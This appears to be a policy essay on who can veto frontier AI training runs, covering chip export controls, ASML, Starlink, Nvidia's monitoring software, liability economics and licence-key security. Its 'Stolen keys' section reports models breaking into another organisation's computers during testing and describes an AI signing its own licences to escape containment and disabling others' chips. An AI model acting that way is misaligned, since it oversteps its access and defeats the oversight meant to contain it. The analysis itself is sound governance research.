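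*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. If that rate continued, after three years a developer could match Grok 4 with about 7,100 H100s running for 90 days, instead of 161,000. It would need about 1,100 if the halving time were five months, or 27,000 if it were 14.

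A developer with few chips may benefit less than this suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the gain came from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and that its advantage over the older design grows with the size of the run. Progress for small models was far slower. The estimate also measures how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous they are.

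The developer might not need a large run. Some companies publish the weights of their models, which others can use or train further. These open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In October, Epoch AI put the gap in hacking and other computer security skills at six to seven months. If these gaps persist, a developer that loses its supplier can have roughly today's best abilities within a year without training a frontier model. To prevent this, a veto holder would also have to block the companies that publish weights.

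### Delay or denial

Better methods do little to help a blocked developer catch the leader, because the leader can use them too and has more chips to use them on. Huawei's record is also fairly encouraging for someone who only wants a delay, because after six years of effort its chips are about four years behind Nvidia's.

The delay to the models has been much shorter. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones on average between 2023 and the beginning of 2026. The veto was only partial during that time, because Chinese developers also had American chips that they had bought legally, rented or smuggled, and they could learn from published research and models. A tighter veto would probably have caused a longer delay, but nobody has tried one for long enough to show how much longer.

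Permanent denial looks much harder. The developer's own progress would have to stop, or the veto holder would have to keep extending its control to smaller runs. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every eight months, a limit of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 2.2 × 10^25 within three years to keep blocking that ability. The limit would then have to cover anyone with about 7,000 H100s, including the many owners whose chips had no lock.

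## Does a veto work when its holder cannot itself act?

A limit on training runs can stay in force for years only if somebody keeps refusing, and most of those who could refuse cannot train a frontier model themselves. ASML makes lithography machines, TSMC makes chips for other companies, and a regulator makes neither. How much a holder's inability to act weakens its veto depends on what it cannot do. It may be unable to train a model, see what a run is for, or reach chips after delivery, or it may be able to refuse only when somebody else orders it to.

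### Four ways of being unable to act

A veto holder that can't train a model can still stop others from training one, because withholding a machine or a signature takes no skill in training. But it lacks the experience to judge what developers tell it. If a developer claims that an extra safety test would double the cost of a run, a company that trains its own models can check the claim against its own costs, while a toolmaker has to take the developer's word or hire someone with training experience.

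A holder that can't see what a run is for has to treat all runs alike. Suppose developers propose 100 runs and five are dangerous. The holder can be sure of stopping the five only by refusing all 100. If it had a test that flagged 90% of the dangerous runs and 10% of the safe ones, refusing the flagged runs would stop an average of 4.5 dangerous runs and 9.5 safe ones. A veto held without such a test is therefore best suited to rules that ignore purpose, such as a limit on size or a general pause. Better chips may not help much, since a run's purpose often depends on facts outside the computation. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could easily tell whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

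A veto holder that can't reach chips after delivery controls only what the customer still needs from it, such as spare parts, repairs and the next order. Monitoring the chips can tell it more about them but doesn't give it any power to stop them. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional monitoring software, which can track chips for American government audits, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. If an audit found misplaced chips, their owner might lose its next order.

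A supplier that may refuse only when ordered to is carrying out somebody else's veto. This helps the supplier, because the order usually binds its competitors too and the supplier doesn't have to explain the lost sale to its shareholders. But the public loses a second check. Suppose a government overlooks 10% of dangerous runs, and a supplier judging independently would overlook 50%. If either could refuse, 5% of dangerous runs would get past both, compared with 10% if the supplier has to wait for orders.

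### Why a holder without a model may be the better one

A company that trains its own models gains when it stops a rival. If Google refused to supply chips to Anthropic and cited safety, nobody outside Google could easily tell whether safety was the real reason. A regulator has no competing model, so developers have less reason to suspect its motives. The same is only partly true of a chip maker with no model of its own, because it might hold shares in one developer or earn much more from one than from the others.

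A state may want a veto because it cannot train a frontier model itself. Aarne and Petrie consider states that are falling behind in AI and fear that a rival's lead will become permanent. Under their simplest arrangement, each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power through operating licences. They don't expect states to do this regularly, but a lagging state would use the threat to persuade the leader to slow down or share its technology.

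They compare the idea with mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which each state holds back from a race for dominance because it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt. Withholding a licence would have much the same effect as sabotage, with less risk of starting a war. It would also give the lagging state something to trade, whereas a supplier that can only approve or reject a finished plan has nothing to trade.

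The lagging state would have to bargain early. It might let the leader continue in return for a promise not to develop certain weapons, such as defences that would make the lagging state's nuclear missiles useless. Aarne and Petrie warn that by the time somebody invented a weapon the promise didn't cover, the lagging state could be at a massive technological and economic disadvantage. If the leader had the factories, it could also escape the veto gradually by making chips without locks. Because this would be gradual, others would have some time to respond. No country currently has a complete supply chain for frontier chips within its borders.

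### What refusal cannot do

A veto holder may want a careful developer to reach a new ability before a careless one does. If the veto holder can't train models itself, it can only block the careless developer's runs and hope that the careful one continues. It also can't propose a safer version of a run, because the developer writes the proposal.

The holder may also be unable to stop every dangerous developer. Suppose three developers are equally advanced and the holder supplies two of them. If it refuses both, the third takes the lead, and that may be the one it trusts least. A company or government with its own frontier model could respond to the third developer in other ways, such as using the model to find and fix software flaws before the rival's model exploited them. A toolmaker cannot respond in these ways, and refusing the two developers it supplies may be worse than doing nothing.

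A veto over training also stops working once the model's weights exist, because using a model takes far fewer chips than training it. According to Aarne and Petrie, a developer that wanted to break rules on training would have to defeat the locks on many chips, but getting a powerful model out of the protected system might require defeating the lock on only one.

Their plan for inspecting new chips gives an idea of the difference. Inspectors would examine perhaps one finished device in a thousand, chosen at random. If a saboteur in the factory had compromised n devices, the chance that the inspectors examined at least one of them would be

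1 − 0.999^n.

| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 10,000, enough for a large training run | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 1, possibly enough to extract a finished model | 0.1% |

An inspection that checks enough devices to expose a plan to train a model in secret with near certainty would therefore almost certainly miss a plan to steal one. Inspectors would have to check nearly every device to be confident of finding a single bad one.

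Aarne and Petrie also mention a veto over large new deployments of existing models. This would preserve some of the holder's power, since a service with millions of users needs many chips, but it would do little to stop a small group from using one copy of the model for a cyberattack. A holder whose main fear is misuse should therefore treat the last renewal before training ends as its last real decision, and insist by then on strong protection for the model's weights.

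### Would a supplier actually refuse?

A supplier loses money when it turns a customer away, while the safety it creates goes mostly to other people. If it considers only its own interest, it refuses when

s × p × H > C.

Here H is the size of the possible harm, p is the amount by which refusing lowers the chance of it, s is the share of the harm that the supplier would bear, and C is the profit it gives up. Suppose a run carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, a refusal would remove that chance entirely, and the supplier would bear 1% of the harm. Refusing is then worth

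0.01 × 0.01 × $1 trillion = $0.1 billion

to the supplier. If the order would bring in $10 billion of profit, the supplier is a hundred times short of a reason to refuse. If the developer had an even chance of finding the same input elsewhere, the value of refusing would fall to $0.05 billion.

The developer can make the same calculation, so it has little reason to change its plans when a supplier threatens to refuse, unless something else has changed the supplier's interests.

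#### Liability

Courts or legislators could make the supplier pay for more of the harm. Suppose the run is worth $100 billion to everybody together, including the supplier's profit of $10 billion, and the harm would amount to $1 trillion. The public would be better off without the run if the chance of harm were above 10%, because 10% of $1 trillion is $100 billion. The chance above which the supplier itself would be better off without the run depends on how much of the harm it has to pay for.

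| Share of the harm the supplier bears | It refuses if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100%, so never |
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

A supplier liable for 10% of the harm makes the same choice as the public would, because it also receives 10% of the benefit. With a larger share of the liability, it refuses too often. A supplier liable for all the harm would refuse a run with a 3% chance of harm, even though the expected harm of $30 billion is far less than the run is worth.

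Liability is limited by what a company owns. A supplier worth $50 billion that was liable for 10% of a $1 trillion harm would owe $100 billion but could lose only $50 billion, so it would accept risks of up to 20%. Insurance could raise the limit somewhat if insurers were willing to cover such losses. Liability fails altogether for the worst outcomes people fear from AI, because a harm that killed millions of people would have no agreed price and might leave no court to hear the case.

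#### Compensation

A government could pay suppliers for the business they turn down. In the original example, the supplier would need more than $9.9 billion to refuse the dangerous run, because it already gains $0.1 billion from avoiding the harm. It would need more than $10 billion to refuse a perfectly safe run. Only a payment between $9.9 billion and $10 billion would make it refuse the dangerous run and accept the safe one, and no government could estimate a company's profits that precisely. If the payment were $11 billion, the supplier would do best to refuse every run and collect the money.

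The government would therefore have to pay only for refusals that an independent body had requested. The supplier could then afford to refuse, but it would be acting on the instructions of the independent body, which would hold the real veto.

#### Law and joint commitments

A legal ban deters suppliers by making violations expensive. If a supplier that broke the ban had a 40% chance of a $50 billion fine, the fine would cost it $20 billion on average, twice its $10 billion profit. The ban also applies to the supplier's competitors, at least those in the same country, so a supplier that obeys doesn't lose the order to one of them.

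A joint commitment among suppliers deals with that last problem but leaves most of the others. Suppose two companies could each fill the order and have an equal chance of winning it. The run stops only if both refuse, and each would then give up an expected $5 billion to avoid $0.1 billion of harm to itself. Each company would therefore still profit by breaking the agreement. The agreement might also be illegal, since competition authorities tend to treat a pact among rivals to turn away a customer as a boycott.

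Governments have more to gain from such a commitment because their citizens bear more of the harm. A group of states that would suffer 60% of the harm would avoid an expected loss of $6 billion by stopping the run. That is less than the supplier's lost profit in this example, but if the chance of harm were 2%, the states would avoid an expected loss of $12 billion, enough to compensate the supplier in full.

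#### When refusing is cheap

The supplier loses the full $10 billion only if it can't sell the goods to anybody else, and in a shortage it often can. If another buyer would pay nearly as much, so that the loss fell to $50 million, even a 1% share of the harm would be reason enough to refuse.

Nvidia's changing attitude to export limits fits this pattern. In 2025 it led lobbying to remove the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American companies priority in buying AI chips. In December 2026 The Standard reported that Nvidia was open to government limits on exports to America's adversaries. By then it had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips. Supporting limits would have cost it far less than before. But it was also under intense political pressure over Megaspeed,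 so money can't be the whole explanation.

A seller that makes a small profit on an order and faces a large penalty for wrongly filling it will refuse whenever it has any doubt, so it will turn down some legitimate orders. This may be why chip sellers went further than the American rule of November 2026 required.

### ASML and the machines it did not ship

ASML is the clearest case of a supplier that has a strong veto but cannot use what it withholds. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and it has no use for them itself because it makes no chips.

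In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell one of these machines to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes how the United States tried to prevent the sale. American rules covered a foreign product sold to China only if American parts made up more than 25% of its value. Commerce Department officials audited the machine and found it fell below that threshold, so Washington had no direct way to block the sale.

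American officials instead held at least four rounds of talks with Dutch officials, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, he received an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. Shortly afterwards the Dutch government decided not to renew the licence, and the $150 million machine stayed in the Netherlands.

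ASML wanted to sell an EUV machine to China. The Dutch government could forbid the sale, while the American government could only ask the Dutch to do so. Neither ASML nor the Dutch government needed to be able to make an AI chip for the refusal to work. More than seven years later, ASML had still not shipped an EUV machine to China.

#### A substitute from the same company

The refusal left Chinese chipmakers free to buy ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print coarser patterns. Engineers can partly compensate by exposing each wafer several times, but this costs more and produces more faulty chips. Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), and Huawei's AI chips depend on them.

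ASML could therefore afford the 2019 refusal partly because it went on selling the substitute. The same sales made the refusal less effective.

The Dutch government later restricted some DUV machines too. ThePrint (2024) reported that one range had needed a Dutch export permit since September 2023, following American pressure. According to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), the government partly revoked a licence for two models around the end of that year, which affected a small number of customers in China and had no material effect on ASML's finances for 2023. For two other models, ASML had to apply to the American government until September 2024, when the Dutch government took over the licensing. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) called this "a technical change", so a veto can pass from one government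 to another without customers noticing.

#### Repairs as a second veto

ASML has more power over machines it has already delivered than Nvidia has over its chips, because the machines need regular maintenance. Fortune (2024) reported that the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing some machines that Chinese customers had bought before the Dutch controls began. Without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would produce a growing share of faulty chips within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

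That would be a very slow way to stop a chip factory, and it would take even longer to affect a training run, because developers would keep the chips they had. Critics of a servicing ban also expect Chinese engineers to take the machines apart, modify them and copy them. In October 2026, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, likewise said a ban on new sales "might slow down China, but it's not going to stop" the country from building its own equipment, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. Dassen has an obvious interest in saying so, but Huawei's progress after it lost access to TSMC suggests he has a point.

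ASML expected revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, with about 20% of it, or roughly €8.9 billion, coming from China. In the third quarter its net profit was about 43% of its sales. If its Chinese business is equally profitable, ASML would lose around €3.8 billion a year by giving it up. Refusing to sell there would make commercial sense only if ASML expected Chinese AI to do it at least that much harm. The case is good evidence that a company that makes no chips can keep an input from a whole country for years, but it is no evidence that a company would choose to, because a government made the decision in each of the refusals described here.

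#### Who can overrule the Dutch

The MATCH Act would give the United States the direct power over foreign toolmakers that it lacked in 2019. As introduced in April, the bill gave allies 150 days to match American controls before the United States could impose its own. That version would also have banned companies from servicing restricted machines, but lawmakers have since changed the bill to allow servicing with American permission.

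The Dutch government shares some of Washington's security concerns but wants to decide on export controls itself. In May the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that each country was responsible for its own export controls and that a control was not the same as a ban, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), a record of questions to ministers. He took his objections to Washington in June, the Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales* reported. In November he said the government would try to stop the MATCH Act from taking effect even if Congress passed it, according to *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, then announced a direct appeal to Congress, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes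 fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported.

China can also make it harder for a supplier to refuse. Under decrees it issued in 2026, a foreign company can face severe penalties if it breaks a contract in order to obey another country's sanctions. ASML could then be punished in China for declining to service a machine and in another country for servicing it. Law makes refusal easier only if the supplier doesn't also have to obey a government that wants the opposite.

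### Starlink near Crimea

In 2022 Ukrainian forces relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and planned to use it to guide sea drones against the Russian fleet at Crimea. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk originally claimed that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast, and that the drones lost their connection and washed ashore.

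Snopes (2023) traced how Isaacson corrected this account after Musk objected. Isaacson said that coverage had not extended to Crimea, and that the Ukrainians had believed it did, then asked Musk to enable it for the attack, which he declined to do. In a further correction, carried by KTVZ, Isaacson said Musk now told him that the policy was older than the attack and that he had only reaffirmed it that night, so the corrected version also depends on Musk's word.

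SpaceX couldn't have carried out the attack itself, but it could prevent it by leaving a service switched off. It also knew what the service was for, because the Ukrainians had to ask for it. If coverage had already been on, SpaceX might have learned of the attack only afterwards. An operating licence that expires gives its issuer the same advantage, because the customer has to request a renewal and the issuer can require it to say what the renewal is for.

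The considerations that discourage a chip supplier from refusing favored refusal here. Musk wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation", according to Fortune (2023). He evidently believed that much of the harm would fall on his own company, and one night's coverage can't have been worth much to it. The Ukrainians seem to have had no other connection ready. Musk said the request came from government authorities, but nobody forced him to grant it.

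The attack he feared did not succeed, so nobody can tell whether he was right that it would have widened the war. If a supplier blocked a training run, there would be the same doubt about its decision, because nobody could test the model the run would have produced.

In a separate incident in September 2022, Musk ordered employees to cut Starlink coverage that was already in use over parts of Ukraine during a counteroffensive, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025). Surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units that used Starlink to help them aim struggled to hit their targets. The investigation relies on unnamed sources, three of whom said that Musk gave the order to a senior engineer and that it covered the area near Beryslav, in the Kherson region, according to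 The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*.

A Ukrainian military official told Reuters that an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed because of the cut-off. But Ukraine later recaptured both Beryslav and the city of Kherson, according to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*. If the report is accurate, the cut-off made one operation fail and delayed the recapture of the area. Similarly, if a developer had a saved copy of the weights and somewhere else to continue training, a cloud provider that cut off the run would probably only delay it.

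### What an effective veto needs

A veto works only if its holder controls an input that the developer can't replace in time. ASML met this condition for EUV machines but weakened the veto by selling DUV machines.

The holder must also get the information it needs while it can still act. For a rule about the size of a training run, a count of chips may be enough. For a rule about dangerous abilities, the holder needs somebody to test the model during training. A toolmaker that refuses to sell a chipmaking machine acts years before any particular run and cannot know what developers will use the chips for.

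The holder must be able to afford to refuse, both at first and at every renewal, and developers will watch for a time when it can't. Being indispensable helps less than one might expect, because a supplier with no competitors can usually charge more and so has more profit to lose by refusing.

Finally, the holder needs protection from governments that might order it to supply or take over the decision. An indispensable supplier is particularly exposed because governments have the most reason to interfere with it. The Dutch government could refuse ASML a licence, and ASML had no comparable power to resist. The Dutch government may itself soon be less able to resist the United States.

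A veto works only if all four conditions hold, so it can fail even if each one is likely to hold. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, the veto would work about 41% of the time.

Few suppliers meet every condition alone, but several parties could meet them together. A cloud provider could report the size of a run and switch off the machines, outside evaluators could test the model, and a regulator could decide whether to veto the run. A law could bind the provider's competitors and protect it from lawsuits. None of these parties would need to be able to train a frontier model. The arrangement would not cover developers that own their data centres, unless the law reached them through their electricity supply or chip licences. It would also depend on a government willing to let its regulator veto a run.

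## What are the dangers of giving someone a veto, and can they be limited?

A regulator that can stop a dangerous training run can also stop a harmless one, whether from error, political pressure or favouritism. A chip maker or cloud provider with the same power may also have a commercial reason to misuse it.

### A veto used for advantage

Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that if governments gained more control over computing power, companies would try to use that control for their own benefit. A leading developer might lobby for a safety test that it had already passed and its smaller rivals could not afford. Centralised power has also helped governments suppress dissent and entrench inequality. Sastry and colleagues saw no sign at the time that providers were using their position for political or ideological ends, but said this might change.

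Two events of 2026 suggest that someone with a veto could misuse it. Musk claimed a right to take chips back from Anthropic if its AI harmed humanity, and Hegseth tried to cut the company off from every military contractor during a dispute over the use of its models. Neither stopped a training run. But if Hegseth had held the key to Anthropic's operating licences, he would not have needed Amazon's or Google's cooperation to stop one.

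The best reply is that governments and landlords already have some of this veto power, and few rules govern how they use it. A law that said who may refuse a run, and on what grounds, would give a developer a basis for challenging a refusal in court. This is a good argument for regulating the refusals suppliers can already make, but a weaker one for a lock in the chip, which would create a power nobody has today.

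### The H20 dispute

China's complaint about the H20, the chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, shows how buyers may react to even the suggestion of such a lock. The US government stopped sales of the chip in April 2025, and Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion as a result. In July the company said sales would resume. By then members of Congress wanted exported chips to report their location. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors, hidden access that could let a manufacturer control a device. Two days later the White House proposed exploring location checks for advanced chips.

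On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor safety risks" of its H20 chip, according to Fortune (2025). The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). The regulator named no expert and described no specific flaw in its statement. Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

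Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that the real threat to Nvidia was a formal security review. A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and the likely fines were trivial for the company. The American memory maker Micron failed a security review in May 2023, less than two months after the review began. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of them.

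China also had a commercial reason to make buyers nervous, since American officials had said publicly that H20 sales would hold back Huawei. But its suspicion had some basis in American politicians' proposals. Nvidia said the H20 contained no lock, but talk of adding one to future chips was enough to put its sales at risk.

#### Nvidia's answer

The following week David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in English and Chinese. It declared that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Reber argued that hackers could exploit a built-in way to disable the chips, which hospitals use in scanners and airports use in radar systems. He said good security relies on several layers, so that no single failure can shut a system down. He also rejected the comparison with wiping a phone remotely, because the phone's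 owner controls that feature.

His historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the American government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Two federal agencies each kept half of every chip's key so that the police could listen in with legal authority. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass this access and still encrypt their calls. Few people bought the chip, and the government abandoned it.

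The comparison with Clipper is only partly fair. Anyone who obtained both halves of a Clipper key could listen to private calls, whereas the key to an operating licence doesn't reveal what a chip is computing. A licence that the buyer knows about is also not a secret backdoor, though Reber's statement treats the two as much the same. His point about single failures is stronger, because it also applies to an openly declared lock.

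#### From optional to compulsory

In Reber's terms, Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence, was at first software that the customer controls rather than a lock that the customer does not control. Installing it was optional when it appeared in December 2025, and Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia could not use it to switch off chips, even in places where the chips were not allowed.

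The distinction became less clear in November 2026, when Nvidia made the software compulsory for smaller cloud companies abroad. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software still can't stop a chip, and that anyone can inspect the program that runs on the customer's servers because it is open source. But a customer that must install it to buy chips has not freely consented. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would begin, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no penalties.

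According to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, Bill Foster, a Democratic US congressman, plans to introduce a bill in early 2027 that would require chips to have a valid licence to run. Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately admitted that the company could add location tracking to its chips but avoided committing to it in writing. In March 2026, the semiconductor industry's trade association called the proposed requirements unworkable.

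Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). China's foreign ministry had dismissed the spying allegations around Nvidia as baseless and accused Washington of using the crisis as a pretext for new restrictions. A chip that needed an American signature to work would confirm what the Chinese regulator alleged in 2025. There is little evidence that any manufacturer has used such a power. *'Kill switch'* (Sharma, 2026) found no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledged remotely disabling commercial chips over an export violation.

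### Living under a foreign off-switch

America's allies have reason to worry too. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, calls remote disabling an enormous transfer of power to the United States. He compares it with the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly. The jet has no kill switch, but it needs constant maintenance, software updates and intelligence data that the United States could withhold.

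Few countries could avoid the problem by using their own computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with AI chips, and an Epoch AI estimate that about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance is in the United States. The European Union set out to raise its share of world chipmaking from 10% to 20% by 2030, but Kellerman cites a forecast of 11.7%.

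These countries are already dependent, as the F-35 example shows, but a lock would make a cutoff take effect much sooner. A country that loses its supply of new chips can keep using its old ones for years, while one whose licences lapse may have only days. A promising way to limit this danger is to give the buyers a share of the keys, so that no single government could stop their chips. They would then be better protected than they are today against a sudden American refusal to renew.

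Gomes adds that restrictions can make AI harder to supervise if people have no approved alternative, because they turn to smuggled chips, informal channels and providers in countries with weaker rules. For the same reason, a country is more likely to accept a lock that comes with reliable access to computing power. Gomes favours an international institution with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

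### Stolen keys

The harm a thief could do with a stolen signing key depends on the design. If chips need licences that expire, a thief with a copy of the key can approve runs but can't stop anyone else's, because the rightful holder can still sign. To stop the chips, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key or keep the authoriser offline until the licences ran out. The guarantee processor is more vulnerable to a stolen key, because whoever can sign its updates could issue a ruleset that forbids everything. A chip that obeyed a remote "stop" command would be more vulnerable still, since a thief could shut down every connected chip with one message.

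Replacing a stolen key may also be impossible. Ansari notes that Petrie's embedded off-switch stores its public keys in mask ROM, memory which cannot be changed after manufacture. Unless the chip had spare keys, licences signed with the stolen key would keep working for as long as the chip did.

The thief might be an AI system. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which showed that a model under test can attack another organisation's computers. A system that could sign its own licences would escape the control meant to contain it. If it could also sign updates, it might disable computers that other people needed, including those they were using to respond.

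The obvious defence is to keep the key offline, in a device that works only when several people are present. This works for rare decisions, such as changing the rules, but not for routine renewals. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example needs 100 million signatures per renewal, so a connected machine would have to produce them. The holders of the offline key could authorise that machine for a short period and limit how many licences it may issue. A thief who broke into the machine would then gain days of use instead of years, provided the chips could check that the authorisation was current.

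Splitting the key among several holders also helps, but the protection depends on how many of them must sign. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of seizing each of five shares, independently of the others, and that a holder whose share is seized can no longer use it. If three signatures are needed, the attacker has about a 0.12% chance of being able to forge licences and the same chance of being able to block them. If all five are needed, forgery becomes almost impossible, but the chance of being able to block licences rises to 23%.

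### Too many hands on the brake

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that digital technology has contributed so much to economic growth largely because most computing is "permissionless". Several veto holders could greatly reduce that contribution by charging for their signatures, even if none of them ever objected to a run.

The French economist Augustin Cournot analyzed this problem in 1838 for sellers whose goods a buyer needs together. Suppose the profits that developers expect from their runs, before any fees, are spread evenly between zero and $12 billion. Each veto holder sets the single fee for its signature that earns it the most, given what the others charge. With n veto holders, each charges 12 ÷ (n + 1) billion dollars.

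| Veto holders | Fee each charges | Total fees | Runs that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 billion | $6 billion | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | $4 billion | $8 billion | 1 in 3 |
| 5 | $2 billion | $10 billion | 1 in 6 |

The five holders together collect an average of about $1.7 billion per proposed run, while a single holder would collect $3 billion. The five prevent more runs and earn less because each sets its fee without considering the income the others lose when that fee deters a run. Non-financial demands would have a similar effect, such as a ministry requiring its own study or a state seeking a concession in an unrelated trade dispute.

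A law could forbid veto holders to charge more than their costs and require them to accept a single shared application and decide on it by a deadline. It would also have to specify whether silence after the deadline counts as consent or refusal.

### When suppliers refuse together

Competition law makes it risky for suppliers to organise a veto themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer complained that a gas industry association had refused to approve its burner and that gas companies then refused to supply gas to anyone who used it. The manufacturer said the tests followed no objective standard and that its competitors influenced them. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. If chip makers and cloud providers agreed to turn away any developer that failed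 their own safety test, the developer could make almost the same complaint.

Suppliers' good intentions would be a poor defence under antitrust law. In 1978 a professional society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its rule against competing on price protected the public from dangerously cheap engineering. The court refused to accept this as a reason to restrict competition. Suppliers would have a stronger defence if they published objective tests and had an independent body apply them, since courts allow industries to set genuine safety standards.

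A dominant supplier that acts alone in refusing customers has more freedom in the United States, where companies may generally choose their customers. European law is stricter if the supplier controls an input that its customers cannot do without. Hilti, which made nail guns, restricted supplies of its cartridges to customers who might use other companies' nails, and argued that those nails were unsafe. In 1991 a European court ruled that it was not a dominant company's job to remove products it thought dangerous from the market on its own initiative, because public authorities existed to do that. A European court would probably tell Nvidia the same if it decided whose training runs were safe enough. Nvidia's staff had already worried about competition law when the company reportedly tried to approve cloud companies' customers for commercial reasons.

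Governments can remove much of the legal risk by ordering the refusal or authorising the agreement. For example, the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against competition claims when they act under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement for national defence. Anyone who wants suppliers to cooperate on safety should seek this kind of authority rather than a general exemption, because competition law is one of the few protections a developer now has against suppliers that might use safety as an excuse.

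### What safeguards can do

Sastry and colleagues proposed five guardrails. Governments should leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, protect privacy, and reserve these controls for harms so large that nobody could compensate the victims afterwards. They should review the thresholds at least once a year, and write limits and procedures into law, including public consultation, internal inspectors, whistleblower protection and review by courts. Later work on shared keys and guarantee processors describes technical ways to enforce some of these guardrails, but these methods create new weaknesses.

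| Safeguard | Danger it reduces | Danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Only the largest runs need permission | Disruption of ordinary computing | Abuse against the few frontier developers |
| Published criteria | Favouritism between applicants | Criteria that suit one company or country |
| Reasons and appeal | Mistaken or arbitrary refusals | Costly delay even for a developer that wins |
| Expiry of the power | A temporary measure becoming permanent | Abuse before the date, or automatic renewal |
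| Keys split across jurisdictions | Misuse or theft in one country | Collusion, and obstruction by a minority |
| Designs that buyers can inspect | Hidden backdoors in the design | Chips that differ from the design |

Limiting what a veto covers does the most good for the least effort. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022, so rules confined to them would not affect most of the equipment on Nvidia's list. They also estimate that renting enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost at least $100 million. Their assumptions about price and speed give about $520 million, which strengthens their point that no university or small company would need permission.

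A veto that starts out covering only a handful of companies may not stay that narrow. To block a capability permanently, it has to cover smaller training runs as better methods let them produce the same capability. People who support a veto because it affects so few companies should therefore expect it only to delay that capability.

Appeals against a veto have to be fast. At the $5.60 per chip-hour that Sastry and colleagues assume, 100,000 chips sitting idle during a 60-day appeal would cost about $800 million. The developer could use the chips for other work if the veto blocked only the disputed run, but not if it shut down the chips.

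A law that makes the power expire would also have to release the chips. If it only abolished the authority, nobody would sign the next licences and every locked chip would stop. The authority could, for example, publish its private key on its last day, so that owners could license their own chips. Until then, a future government could extend the power with a short amendment, because the locks would still be in place.

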